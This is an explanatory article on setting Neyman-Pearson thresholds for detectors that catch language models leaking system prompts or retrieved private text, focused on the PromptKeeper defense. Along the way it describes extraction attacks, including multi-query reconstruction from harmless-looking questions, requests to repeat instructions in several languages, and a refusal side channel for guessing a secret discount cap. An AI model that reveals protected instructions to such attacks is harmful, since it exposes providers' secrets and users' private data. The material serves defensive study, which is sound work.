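# Using a Neyman-Pearson threshold to control false alarms when detecting leaked content from language models

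## What does a leak detector decide, and what does the Neyman-Pearson lemma offer it?

A Neyman-Pearson threshold is a cut-off for a detector's score that keeps one kind of error at or below a rate chosen in advance and, within that limit, makes the other kind as rare as possible. It is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published the underlying result in 1933. Radar engineers use it to set their alarms, and its use in detecting leaks from language models is newer. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on everything in its context, which often includes text that the user is not supposed to see. A leak detector scores each response before it goes out and flags it if the score suggests that it discloses the hidden text.

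### Hidden text and how it gets out

The hidden text is usually a system prompt, the instructions that a service provider places before the user's query. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), which presents a leak detector of this kind, explains that these prompts set the model's tone, structure its answers and restrict what it will help with, and that many contain business information or secret values. For a company that builds on a widely available model, the prompt may be worth more than the model.

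*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs alongside the system prompt as parts of the context. Retrieved documents raise the same problem as system prompts whenever they come from a private collection. In a medical example from *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the system retrieves a patient's account of a spinal disorder, including the patient's current age and age when the parents noticed the disorder, and the model repeats the account almost word for word in its answer to someone else.

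Verbatim copying is the easy case. Nayan and colleagues also count near-verbatim and semantically equivalent reconstructions as leakage, and the pieces may arrive over several responses. A user can ask for the instructions in French, or in other words, and a filter that looks for stretches of text shared with the prompt will then find little, as Jiang and colleagues point out. (There is a fainter channel still: Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, recovered secrets from outputs that neither stated nor implied them.)

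A language model can disclose a secret even when it is told not to. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) audited 363 models in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* and got 296 to disclose a secret string that the system prompt ordered them to protect. That count includes any model that gave way once to a persistent attacker, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary response leaks, but it does show why a provider might want a check outside the model. OWASP, a body that catalogues software security risks, recommends an independent system that inspects outputs in its guidance *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. Its first advice, though, is to keep credentials out of the system prompt and not to treat the prompt as a secret, which leaves a detector to protect whatever sensitive content remains there.

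### The score: mean log-likelihood

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the context and the tokens it has already written, and a sampling routine picks one. If the tokens of a response had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ when the routine picked them, the mean log-likelihood of the response is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i .$$

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm, and therefore M, is at most 0. The closer M is to 0, the higher the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Here are two five-token responses with invented probabilities and their natural logarithms. The first is benign, meaning that it answers an ordinary query and discloses nothing. The second repeats an instruction from the system prompt.

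| Position | Benign response | p | log p | Copied instruction | p | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happy | 0.40 | −0.92 | Never | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| 2 | to | 0.90 | −0.11 | offer | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | help | 0.70 | −0.36 | refunds | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 4 | with | 0.25 | −1.39 | after | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 5 | that | 0.50 | −0.69 | May | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Mean (M) | | | −0.69 | | | −0.12 |

Undoing the logarithm turns M back into a typical probability per token: about 0.50 for the benign response and 0.88 for the copied one. Averaging matters because the plain sum of the logarithms sinks with every further token, and long responses would score low just for being long. (The formula printed by Jiang and colleagues adds n terms and divides by n − 1. With five tokens that would move M by a quarter; with three hundred the difference is negligible.)

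Copied text scores high because much of ordinary language repeats itself, and models learn to exploit this. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus occur earlier in the same 4,000-token context. Models trained on such text develop induction heads, a type of attention head, the component through which a model draws on earlier positions in its context. If the current token appeared earlier, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it there. Once a response has begun to reproduce a passage from the context, each copied token therefore makes the next one more predictable. The first token of the passage has no copied token before it, which is why "Never" has the lowest probability in the copied example.

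*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) measured the effect in GPT-2, an early model. The test text was a short story containing a list of ten nouns, then more of the story, then a second list. The study measured surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word, which is lower for likelier words. When the second list repeated the first, its median surprisal (leaving out the opening noun) was 2% of the first list's. It was 58% when the same nouns appeared in a new order and 96% when the nouns were new. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in ordinary prose, with surprisal close to zero for newspaper paragraphs that the context already contained.

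Changing only the order of the words removed 58% of the advantage of having them in the context. A paraphrase or a translation changes more than the order, so M should be weaker evidence of those leaks than of verbatim ones. Some models also copy poorly. Godey and Artzi gave standard models of 1.7 billion parameters a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. When the two copies totaled 2,048 tokens, one model predicted the second copy worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would have. A long random string far back in a small model's context may therefore not score high when it leaks.

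A high M does not prove a leak, either. A stock refusal is predictable whatever the system prompt contains. A passage the user pasted in and asked the model to repeat is also predictable, because the model copies public text by the same mechanism as secret text.

### Two ways to be wrong

So the scores of benign and leaking responses overlap, and a detector that must flag a response or let it through will sometimes err.

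| | Detector flags the response | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Benign response | False alarm | Correct |
| Leaking response | Correct | Missed leak |

When a detector raises a false alarm, the provider blocks or replaces a response that was fine, and the user loses a good answer. When it misses a leak, the provider's secret gets out. The false-alarm rate is the share of *benign* responses that the detector flags, and the missed-leak rate is the share of *leaking* responses that it lets through. If high scores suggest a leak, raising the cut-off lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the missed-leak rate, and lowering it does the reverse.

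Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the one whose wrongful rejection the tester wants to limit, and the other is the alternative hypothesis. The significance level, α, is the chosen upper limit on the probability of rejecting the null when it is true. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. These definitions don't settle whether the null should be "this response is benign" or "this response leaks", which causes a good deal of confusion. If the null is "this response is benign", α limits false alarms, and power is the share of leaks caught. PromptKeeper instead uses "this response leaks" as the null, so α limits missed leaks, and power is the share of benign responses that pass.

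### What the lemma promises

Take the benign null. Let $p_0$ be the probability density of whatever the detector observes when the response is benign, and $p_1$ its density when the response leaks. The likelihood ratio of an observation $x$ is $L(x) = p_1(x)/p_0(x)$: how many times more probable the observation is under a leak than under a benign response. For any α between 0 and 1, the Neyman-Pearson lemma then guarantees a cut-off λ such that the following rule has a false-alarm rate of exactly α, and no other rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α misses fewer leaks:

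- flag the response if $L(x) > \lambda$;
- let it through if $L(x) < \lambda$;
- if $L(x) = \lambda$, flag it with some fixed probability η.

The threshold λ is the smallest value that the likelihood ratio of a benign response exceeds with probability at most α. The ratio depends on the leak distribution, but once the ratio is defined, finding λ requires only the benign distribution.

The randomising term in the clause about ties matters only when the score has a discrete distribution, as *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) notes. A worked example in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Tabri, 2026) shows that it can then matter a great deal. To adapt the example to leaks, suppose that a crude detector returns one of three scores.

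| Score | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benign responses | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of leaking responses | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Suppose the limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.35. Flagging only high scores gives a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and catches half of the leaks. Flagging middle scores too would raise the false-alarm rate to 0.5, above the limit. The lemma's rule is to flag every high score and toss a fair coin to decide whether to flag each middle one. The false-alarm rate is then 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, and the detector catches 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 of the leaks. With a limit of 0.05, a detector without the coin could flag nothing, because even the rarest score among benign responses occurs a fifth of the time.

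M can take so many values that exact ties hardly ever occur, and a detector based on it can do without the coin. Ties are more common with coarser scores, such as a rating from 1 to 5, so a detector based on one may need the coin.

The harder condition is that both distributions must be completely specified. A hypothesis that meets this condition is called simple, and one with unknown parameters is called composite. As *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) explains, the lemma does not extend to composite hypotheses, because the best test statistic would in general depend on the values of the unknown parameters. In some exceptions, one test is the most powerful for every value of the parameters, but a designer cannot assume that leak detection is one of them. "The response leaks the system prompt" covers a verbatim copy, a French translation and a loose summary, and each has its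 own distribution of scores. A designer can make the hypothesis simple by fixing the mixture, say 60% copies, 25% translations and 15% summaries, and the lemma then applies to that mixture. If attackers turn to translations, the false-alarm rate does not change, but the missed-leak rate does, and the rule may no longer be the best available.

### Why no other rule does better

The proof is short. The detector's false alarm rate may be at most α. Flagging a given kind of response adds its probability under $p_0$ to the false alarm rate and its probability under $p_1$ to the detection rate, so the likelihood ratio $p_1/p_0$ is the detection gained per unit of false alarm. The detector therefore does best by flagging the responses with the highest ratios first and stopping when the false alarm rate reaches α.

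To make this exact, leave ties aside, let $R^*$ be the set of responses that the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and let $R$ be the set that some rival rule flags, with no more false alarms. Write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the probabilities of a set under the two hypotheses. Responses in both sets contribute equally to both rules and cancel. Any response that only $R^*$ contains has a likelihood ratio above λ, so its probability under a leak is more than λ times its probability under the benign null. Any response that only $R$ contains has a ratio of at most λ. Hence

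$$P_1(R^*) - P_1(R) \;\ge\; \lambda\,[\,P_0(R^*) - P_0(R)\,] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The last step holds because the rival region's false-alarm probability is no higher than that of $R^*$. So exchanging responses in $R^*$ for others within this limit never catches more leaks. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) proves the lemma in its appendix by comparing two rejection regions this way.

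Tabri derives the lemma in a different way, which also gives a useful bound: the false-alarm rate and the missed-leak rate of any rule add up to at least the probability mass that the two distributions share. In the three-score example, the shared mass is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. The coin-tossing rule meets this bound exactly, since both of its error rates are 0.35. If the overlap is large, no threshold can make both error rates low, so the detector needs a better score.

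### What a single number throws away

The observation $x$ could in principle be the whole response, but Jiang and colleagues call the two densities over whole responses intractable, because a response is a long sequence of discrete tokens. They replace the response with M and compare the distributions of M. The lemma still applies, but it guarantees only that the resulting test is the most powerful among tests that use M alone.

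Any rule based on M is also a rule based on the response, because the response (with its context and the model) determines M. The best rule for whole responses is therefore at least as good as the best rule for M, and it is better whenever M lumps together responses that ought to be kept apart. Suppose, with invented and rather extreme numbers, that 10% of benign responses are stock refusals with a high M and the other 90% are ordinary answers with a low M, while 70% of leaks are verbatim copies with a high M and 30% are paraphrases with a low M. Someone who reads the responses next to the system prompt can tell all four kinds apart and make no errors. A detector that uses only whether M is high or low, and may raise false alarms on 10% of benign responses, will flag every response with a high M. It catches the copies but misses every paraphrase, and the stock refusals it flags use up the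 entire 10% allowance.

The data processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this. Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, apply it to classifiers. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and determines how fast the best test's error rate falls as independent observations accumulate. Summarizing the observations can reduce or preserve this divergence, but never increase it.

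The likelihood ratio of the whole response is a single number, yet it keeps all the information the test needs. In one experiment, Aksoy and colleagues use two four-dimensional Gaussian clouds that differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, so that coordinate alone supports the best possible test. M generally loses some of the information needed, because it measures how probable the response was with the hidden text in the context but not how probable it would have been without it. A stock refusal is likely in both cases, while a copied instruction is likely only when the hidden text is present, yet the two responses can have the same M. Comparing the two likelihoods would help to separate them, but it requires running the response through the model a second time.

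If a detector uses only M, the Neyman-Pearson lemma still determines the form of its rule. The detector flags a response when the density of its M value among leaks, divided by the density of that value among benign responses, exceeds the cut-off. If this ratio always increases with M, the detector can flag every response whose M is above a single value.

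## How does PromptKeeper turn a response into a leak decision?

PromptKeeper applies this kind of rule in a running service. For each system prompt, the provider fits one distribution of M to responses that leak the prompt and another to responses that the model writes without seeing the prompt. For each new response, PromptKeeper compares the density of its M under the two fits. If the response looks too much like a leak, the user instead gets a response that the model writes under a harmless substitute prompt.

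### What the attacker can do

Jiang and colleagues consider a provider with a secret system prompt $p$. A user sends a query $q$, the model writes a response $r$ from $p$ and $q$, and the user sees only $r$. An attacker can send many queries and choose each one after reading the earlier responses. The attacker can then combine the responses into a guess at the prompt, using anything from cutting and pasting to a neural network trained to reconstruct it. The attacker may know roughly which model the service runs, but has no access to its weights, internal states, token probabilities or side-channel measurements.

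An attacker's queries can look harmless. One attack in the tests asks the model for short descriptions of itself, example questions and situations in which it would be useful, then passes 64 responses to a second model that reconstructs the prompt. Ordinary users ask the same things, so it is hard to detect this attack from the queries. Inspecting the responses at least means checking the text that would leak the prompt.

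PromptKeeper still evaluates each response separately, while the attacker combines them. Nayan and colleagues object that such defenses pick up little of an attack that becomes apparent only over several exchanges. Their system, AdvGuard, looks for suspicious patterns across the queries in a session. But it doesn't examine the responses, so it can detect an extraction attempt but not whether the attempt worked.

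### The two hypotheses

The obvious approach would be to measure how much of the prompt a response reveals and flag anything above a limit. Jiang and colleagues reject this because they know of no reliable measure: what counts as private depends on the context, and a similarity score between two texts doesn't capture it. Scoring the attacker's guess doesn't help either, since a better attacker might have extracted more from the same responses. They turn instead to a reference point that needs no such measure, namely what the responses would look like if the model had never had the prompt. Their hypotheses are

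$$H_0: I(r;p) > 0, \qquad H_1: I(r;p) = 0 .$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. So under $H_0$ the response carries some information about the prompt, and under $H_1$ it carries none. Because the null hypothesis is that a leak occurred, α limits the probability of missing a leak.

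Mutual information is a property of random variables, so it can't be measured for one response to one fixed prompt. In practice, the test checks which of two populations a response resembles more. The zero-leakage hypothesis, $H_1$, is also never quite true in a live service, because any response the model writes with $p$ in its context depends on $p$ to some extent. If the prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, for example, any pirate speech in the response carries information about the prompt. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat zero leakage as a reference point for the comparison rather than a state the service could operate in. Still, $H_0$ as written covers far more than the disclosures a provider would mind.

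They also liken α to the parameter ε in differential privacy, which adds noise to a computation so that its output reveals little about any one person's data. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing about any one person, and a larger ε gives up some privacy to make the output more useful. The two parameters are related, since ε limits how well *any* test on the output can detect whether a given person's data was used. But PromptKeeper's α describes only one test on one statistic, so it doesn't limit what an attacker could learn by analyzing the same responses in some other way.

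### From the ratio to a decision

Let $f^{\text{other}}$ be the density of a response under $H_0$ and $f^{\text{zero}}$ its density under $H_1$. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(r; p, q) = \frac{f^{\text{other}}_{p,q}(r)}{f^{\text{zero}}_{p,q}(r)},$$

and PromptKeeper rejects $H_0$ when $\Lambda < c$, where $c$ satisfies

$$\Pr[\Lambda < c \mid H_0] = \alpha .$$

If PromptKeeper rejects $H_0$, it treats the response as safe and sends it. If $\Lambda \ge c$, it raises the alarm. As in the lemma's rule for the benign null, the leak density is in the numerator, so large ratios suggest a leak, but the leak distribution now determines the cut-off $c$. Jiang and colleagues use α = 0.05 by default, a value they chose by experiment, and also try values from 0.01 to 0.5.

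In practice, PromptKeeper applies the test to $M(r; p, q)$, the mean log-likelihood of the response with both the system prompt and the query in the model's context. It models the distribution of $M$ under each hypothesis as a Gaussian, so the provider has to estimate four numbers for each system prompt: a mean and a variance under each hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues justify the Gaussian as established practice and as convenient, because its few parameters can be estimated from few samples.

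Suppose, with invented numbers, that M has a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for leaking responses, and a mean of −0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for zero-leakage responses. For α = 0.05, the equation above gives $c$ as about 2.4.

| M of the new response | Density under the leak fit | Density under the zero-leakage fit | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0.009 | 2.13 | 0.004 | Send |
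| −0.42 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 2.0 | Send |
| −0.40 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 3.6 | Regenerate |
| −0.25 | 3.99 | 0.03 | 135 | Regenerate |

PromptKeeper sends the response with an M of −0.42 even though that score is twice as probable under the leak fit as under the other fit. The test would simply choose the fit that matches M better only if $c$ were 1, although Jiang and colleagues summarize it that way. In this example, the ratio rises with M over the whole possible range, so the rule is equivalent to a cut-off at M = −0.41, with 5% of the leak Gaussian below it.

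### Where the two Gaussians come from

The provider needs a calibration set for each hypothesis to fit the Gaussians, but the description of the method and the experiments differ on this point.

Nobody can compute $I(r;p)$ for a given response, so PromptKeeper defines its two distributions by how responses are generated. A response that the model writes with $p$ in its context should depend on $p$, so the leak distribution covers all such responses "across all possible real-world queries". The zero-leakage distribution covers responses that the model writes without $p$, to queries unrelated to $p$. This second definition assumes that the model itself contains no information about the prompt, since the prompt would otherwise be redundant. The assumption seems safe for a trade secret but is false for a stock instruction such as "be concise", though nobody needs to hide such instructions.

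Taken literally, the procedure for building the leak distribution would make PromptKeeper regenerate most of the service's responses. The distribution would consist of the responses that a model writes with its system prompt to all real-world queries, which is the service's ordinary traffic. PromptKeeper sends a response only if it rejects $H_0$, and the provider sets $c$ so that the test rejects $H_0$ for a share α of the leak distribution. With α = 0.05 and an accurate fit, PromptKeeper would send one response in twenty and regenerate the other nineteen.

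In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues use a more sensible procedure. For the leak distribution, they leave the system prompt in place and send a single extraction-style request, which asks for an instruction to repeat everything above in several languages. They expect the responses to leak the prompt in those languages. For the zero-leakage distribution, they remove the prompt and ask the model for short example questions on which it could help more than a search engine would. The leak Gaussian then comes closer to describing actual disclosure, and α limits how often the detector misses leaks of that kind. The kind is narrow, however, because the fit includes no summaries, and a loose English summary of the prompt may have a quite different M from a numbered list of translations.

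The extraction request is also ambiguous. Read literally, it asks the model to translate one short sentence, and a model that did only that would disclose nothing. Jiang and colleagues cite intuition as their reason for expecting leaks. A provider who copies the procedure would benefit from reading the calibration responses and discarding any that contain no part of the prompt.

Most of the service's responses are harmless answers to ordinary questions, written with the real prompt in context, and neither calibration set contains responses like these. The provider also fits the Gaussians once per system prompt, not once per query as the subscript $q$ in the formulas suggests, so it uses the same pair whether the response is a poem or code.

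### Details that a reimplementation has to settle

Jiang and colleagues have released their evaluation code, along with a toy example for checking the installation. The paper doesn't specify the number of calibration responses, the context in which to score the responses written without the prompt, or how $c$ is calculated, so anyone who reimplements PromptKeeper from the paper alone will have to decide these details themselves.

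The calibration requests leave the number of questions or languages blank, and the paper gives no total. It also doesn't specify whether a numbered list counts as one response or several. The choice affects the variance estimate because items in one list share a context and tend to be similar, so twenty of them provide less information about the spread of M than twenty separate responses would.

M also depends on whether the system prompt is in the context during scoring. Suppose the prompt tells the model to answer in French, and the model, running without the prompt, writes "Happy to help with that" with the probabilities from the earlier table, which give an M of −0.69. If the provider then restores the prompt and scores the same words, an English opening becomes very unlikely. If the probability of "Happy" falls from 0.40 to 0.01 and the other four stay the same, M drops to −1.43.

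This isn't peculiar to French. For responses that the model writes without the prompt, the average loss in total log-likelihood from adding the prompt is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid q) - \log P(r \mid p, q)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p, q)\big) \ge 0 .$$

M divides by the response's length, so the inequality doesn't carry over exactly to M, but M will usually fall too. Scoring with the prompt therefore tends to give the zero-leakage Gaussian a lower mean than scoring without it.

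Jiang and colleagues probably scored the zero-leakage responses with the prompt in the context. The definition of M, which has $p$ in the context, suggests this, and so does their reason for testing only open models. They say the method needs the likelihood of a *designated* response, which commercial services didn't provide. A provider that scored responses only in the context in which the model wrote them wouldn't need this ability, because it could collect the probabilities during generation.

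The choice may change fewer decisions than expected. As long as the ratio rises with M, the leak Gaussian alone determines the cut-off in M, and moving the zero-leakage Gaussian changes only the false-alarm rate the provider would predict from the fits. But if scoring without the prompt lifts the zero-leakage Gaussian's mean above the leak Gaussian's, the ratio falls as M rises (exactly so if the variances are equal), and PromptKeeper flags *low* scores as leaks. A provider should check which fit has the higher mean before trusting any alarm.

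The provider can find $c$ by simulation. It draws many values of M from the leak Gaussian, computes the ratio for each, and sets $c$ to the value below which a fraction α of the ratios fall.

### What happens after an alarm

When the test flags a leak, PromptKeeper discards the response and has the model answer the same query again under a dummy prompt. The dummy prompt is in the same language as the real one and roughly the same length, but contains only general instructions that the model would follow anyway. The new response can't copy the real prompt because the model no longer has it in context.

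A plain refusal can reveal the secret it is meant to protect, even though it is simpler and services commonly use it for harmful responses. Suppose a shop's system prompt caps discounts at some whole percentage between 1 and 50. An attacker asks the assistant to repeat "the maximum discount is 1%", then the same sentence with 2%, and so on. If the service refuses whenever a response contains something from the prompt, the single refusal reveals the cap. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this side channel with a toy example and reproduce it experimentally. The attack should be noisier against a detector that uses only M, because text that the model copies from the query tends to have a high M whether or not the guess is right, so the service would refuse some wrong guesses too.

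Jiang and colleagues' standard is that the final response should look the same whether or not the original one leaked. Regeneration comes closer to this than refusal does, but an attacker may still notice the switch, for example if an assistant that normally talks like a pirate suddenly stops. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the replacement may follow the original prompt less closely. Regeneration also roughly doubles the user's wait, which is another clue. The threat model excludes side-channel measurements, which favors the defense because anyone who can send a query can also time the answer.

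Regeneration also changes how a false alarm affects the user. The user still gets an answer, but the model writes it without the provider's instructions. If the shop's refund rules are in the system prompt, the new answer may confidently state the wrong rules, and the customer has no way of knowing. If the model had openly refused, the customer would at least have known to ask elsewhere.

### What the provider needs, and what it costs

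PromptKeeper needs the system prompt, each response before the user sees it, the log-probability of every token in that response, and the ability to generate another response. A company that runs its own model has all of these, but one that uses a vendor's model has only what the vendor exposes. Jiang and colleagues tested two open models, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, because OpenAI's models at the time returned log-probabilities only for the five most likely tokens at each position, and only for text the model had just generated. Nayan and colleagues say one of AdvGuard's main advantages over such defenses is that it needs only the incoming queries.

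The fitted Gaussians also depend on the sampling temperature. In the tests, the models sampled at temperature 1, so they picked tokens with exactly the probabilities they had computed. A lower temperature favors the likelier tokens, which would raise M for nearly every response if the provider kept scoring with the original probabilities. A provider who changes the temperature or the model should therefore fit the Gaussians again.

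Checking a response takes little extra computation because the model already computes the token probabilities needed for M as it writes, and evaluating two Gaussian densities takes almost no time. Only an alarm adds a substantial delay, because it requires a second response. Jiang and colleagues accept this delay for attackers, which is reasonable, but a benign user waits just as long after a false alarm.

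Calibration also takes little compute if the prompt stays the same. Jiang and colleagues assume that a provider typically keeps a system prompt for a long time, which is reasonable for a simple chatbot. If calibration takes 200 responses of 300 tokens each, it generates 60,000 tokens, or 0.06 tokens per query over a million queries. But many applications insert the date, the user's account details or retrieved documents into the hidden text, so it changes between requests. A provider who recalibrated for every request would have to generate 200 responses to check each one.

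The provider can reuse the responses that the model writes without the prompt, because they don't depend on it. They only need to be rescored in the new context, which takes much less computation than generating them. The leaking responses have to be new each time, because they contain the hidden text. The provider could instead fit the Gaussians once, with a typical set of documents in place, and use them for every request. But the leak Gaussian would then describe leaks of those documents, and a leak of a patient record or contract that arrived later might have a very different M.

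## Which responses should the null distribution describe?

The significance level, α, limits errors only on the responses that the null distribution describes. PromptKeeper's null describes leaking responses, so a provider who sets α to 0.05 is asking that at most 5% of leaks go undetected. α doesn't limit the share of benign responses that the detector then flags, which could be 1% or 60% depending on how much the distributions for leaking and benign responses overlap.

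Choosing α limits only one of the two error rates. If the null describes leaks, a detector that flags every response satisfies any α because it never misses a leak, but every benign user gets a replacement answer. If the null describes benign responses, a detector that flags nothing satisfies any α and lets every leak out. The Neyman-Pearson rule improves on both detectors by making the other error as rare as the overlap between the leak and benign distributions allows, but it doesn't guarantee the provider a specific limit on that error.

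### A footnote that mixes two nulls

PromptKeeper's α limits missed leaks, but it is easy to misread as a limit on false alarms because "false positive" means a false alarm in most writing about detectors. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues instead count a false positive when the test "incorrectly indicates zero leakage when leakage actually exists". This fits their null hypothesis, which is that leakage exists. But the same footnote defines a true positive as "correctly detected non-zero leakage", which doesn't fit. A positive result is a rejection of the null, so a true positive should be a zero-leakage response that the test correctly clears.

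The slip matters because the lemma is about maximizing one rate while holding the other fixed. Under the footnote's definitions, both rates describe leaking responses. If 5% of them pass, the test catches the other 95%. The two rates would always add up to 1, so fixing one would leave nothing to maximize. With the second definition corrected, the test maximizes the share of zero-leakage responses that it sends.

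The rest of the paper supports the corrected reading. Jiang and colleagues say they minimize the false negative rate to preserve capability, which makes sense only if a false negative is a false alarm. When they raised α from 0.01 to 0.5, the answers followed the system prompt better and protection weakened slightly. With a benign null, raising α would have had the opposite effect, because the detector would have flagged and replaced more responses.

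### Three populations to choose from

| The null distribution describes | What α limits | Does PromptKeeper fit this distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written without the prompt | Flags on responses that the service doesn't normally produce | Yes |
| Benign responses written with the prompt | False alarms | No |
| Leaking responses | Missed leaks of the kinds sampled | Yes |

If a provider tries to limit false alarms by using PromptKeeper's existing zero-leakage Gaussian as the null, a threshold set at α = 0.05 would flag 5% of the responses that the model writes *without* the prompt. In deployment, however, the detector checks only responses that the model writes with the real prompt in place.

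The two populations can differ a lot. If a shop's prompt tells the assistant to open every answer with "Welcome to Harbour Shoes", every benign answer will begin with those four words, which the model copies from its context at probabilities near 1, while no prompt-free response will. More generally, when a model scores text with a given prompt, it tends to give a higher likelihood to text it wrote from that prompt than to text it wrote without it. Benign traffic will therefore tend to have a higher M than the prompt-free responses, and the realized false-alarm rate will probably exceed 5%.

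To limit false alarms, the provider needs benign responses that the model writes, with the system prompt in place, to ordinary users' queries. A running service has these in its logs, and a new one can invent queries. For difficult queries, it could use the method of Jiang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write questions for each system prompt that the model would answer very differently without the prompt. They used the questions to rate how well the answers followed the prompt, not to fit a distribution, but the answers are benign responses that a detector might mistake for leaks. The provider would still have to mix these questions with easier queries in realistic proportions, because the false-alarm rate is an average over the traffic.

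Logged traffic needs cleaning before the provider uses it to set the cut-off. Suppose that 2% of the logged responses are leaks, that all of them have a higher M than any benign response, and that the provider sets the cut-off to flag the top 1% of the log. The cut-off then falls in the middle of the leaks, and the detector misses half of them. The false-alarm rate stays well below its limit, but the detector catches far fewer leaks than it could have. An attacker who knows when the provider is collecting the calibration set could cause this deliberately by sending queries that produce high-scoring responses.

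The log should also exclude failed attacks. When the model refuses an extraction request, its response discloses nothing, but it isn't a response to an ordinary user. Stock refusals tend to have a high M, so keeping them would raise the cut-off for everyone, and the only benefit would be fewer false alarms for attackers.

### Which error should get the promise?

The choice of null matters because the provider knows one distribution much better than the other. If it knew both exactly, the choice would hardly matter, because either null leads to a cut-off on the same likelihood ratio, and the provider could compute both error rates for every cut-off and pick the pair it preferred.

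The argument for a leak null is that a missed leak can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm gives one user a worse answer, whereas a single disclosure may be enough to make a secret worthless. A provider with such a secret wants to limit missed leaks and can accept an unknown number of false alarms. Under a leak null, the detector also treats each response as a leak until the score gives enough evidence against it, which is the default this provider would want.

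The limit on missed leaks covers only the kinds of leak in the calibration set, but the attacker chooses the kind. PromptKeeper's leak Gaussian comes from a request for translations. Of the sixteen extraction requests in Jiang and colleagues' tests, six ask for a translation, nine ask the model to repeat or spell-check its instructions, and one asks for a summary. The previous section's invented leak Gaussian had a mean of −0.25 and put the cut-off at M = −0.41. If summaries of the prompt had a mean of −0.50 and the same standard deviation of 0.10, about 80% of them would fall below the cut-off and go undetected, even though the test's nominal missed-leak rate is 5%.

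"The response leaks" is a composite null, and a test has significance level α only if its error rate is at most α for *every* distribution that the null includes. A provider can approximate this by computing a cut-off for each known kind of leak and using the strictest. In the example, limiting missed summaries to 5% would lower the cut-off to about −0.66, and the detector would then flag about 40% of the zero-leakage responses instead of 3%. This still wouldn't guarantee the 5% limit for kinds of leak that the provider hadn't thought of.

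A benign null doesn't have this problem, because attackers don't decide what ordinary users ask. As long as attackers can't tamper with the calibration set, the limit on false alarms holds even when they invent new attacks. The provider has to recalibrate when the model, the prompt or the ordinary traffic changes, but it can observe all of these. It can also plan for false alarms. With a million benign responses a day and α = 0.01, it should expect to replace at most 10,000 of them.

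But setting the threshold from the benign null doesn't limit missed leaks. If M can't distinguish a summary of the prompt from an ordinary answer, the detector will miss nearly every summary while keeping its false-alarm rate at 1%. The provider has to measure the miss rate separately, by running as many attacks as it can and counting the misses. That measurement covers only known attacks, so it can't guarantee the miss rate on others.

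For most services the benign null seems the better choice, because the provider can sample benign responses, which are the ones the false-alarm guarantee covers. The case for a leak null is strongest when leaking the secret would be disastrous, but for credentials, following OWASP's advice to keep them out of the prompt is better than relying on either null. A provider that wants to limit both false alarms and missed leaks can compute a cut-off from each null. If no single cut-off meets both limits, it can send the responses that score between the two cut-offs to a slower check, such as a person or a second model.

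### If any dependence counts as a leak

A leak null also needs a definition of a leak. PromptKeeper's formal definition counts any mutual information between response and prompt as a leak. As the pirate example showed, that covers nearly every useful response the model writes with the prompt, because a prompt that left no trace in the responses would have no effect.

One of the prompts that Jiang and colleagues reproduce is for HumanWriterGPT, an assistant that writes articles designed to rank well in search engines. One test question is whether it can code a simple program. It should decline, and the judge is instructed to give a low rating to answers outside the prompt's scope, however helpful. But the refusal reveals information about the prompt, because a model without the prompt would probably have written the program. The refusal is therefore a success by the paper's quality measure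 even though it counts as a leak under the null hypothesis.

Counting a response as a leak only if it reveals more than some number of bits, rather than any information at all, doesn't help, because mutual information measures how much a response reveals and the provider cares about what it reveals. Suppose that a prompt contains a ten-digit customer service phone number, which the assistant should give to anyone who asks, and a four-digit PIN, which it should give to nobody. If the digits are random, the phone number carries about 33 bits and the PIN about 13, so any limit that allows the phone number also allows the PIN.

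A better definition would separate the secret part of the prompt, $s$, from the rest, $u$, and ask whether the response still depends on $s$ once $u$ is fixed:

$$I(r; s \mid u) > 0 .$$

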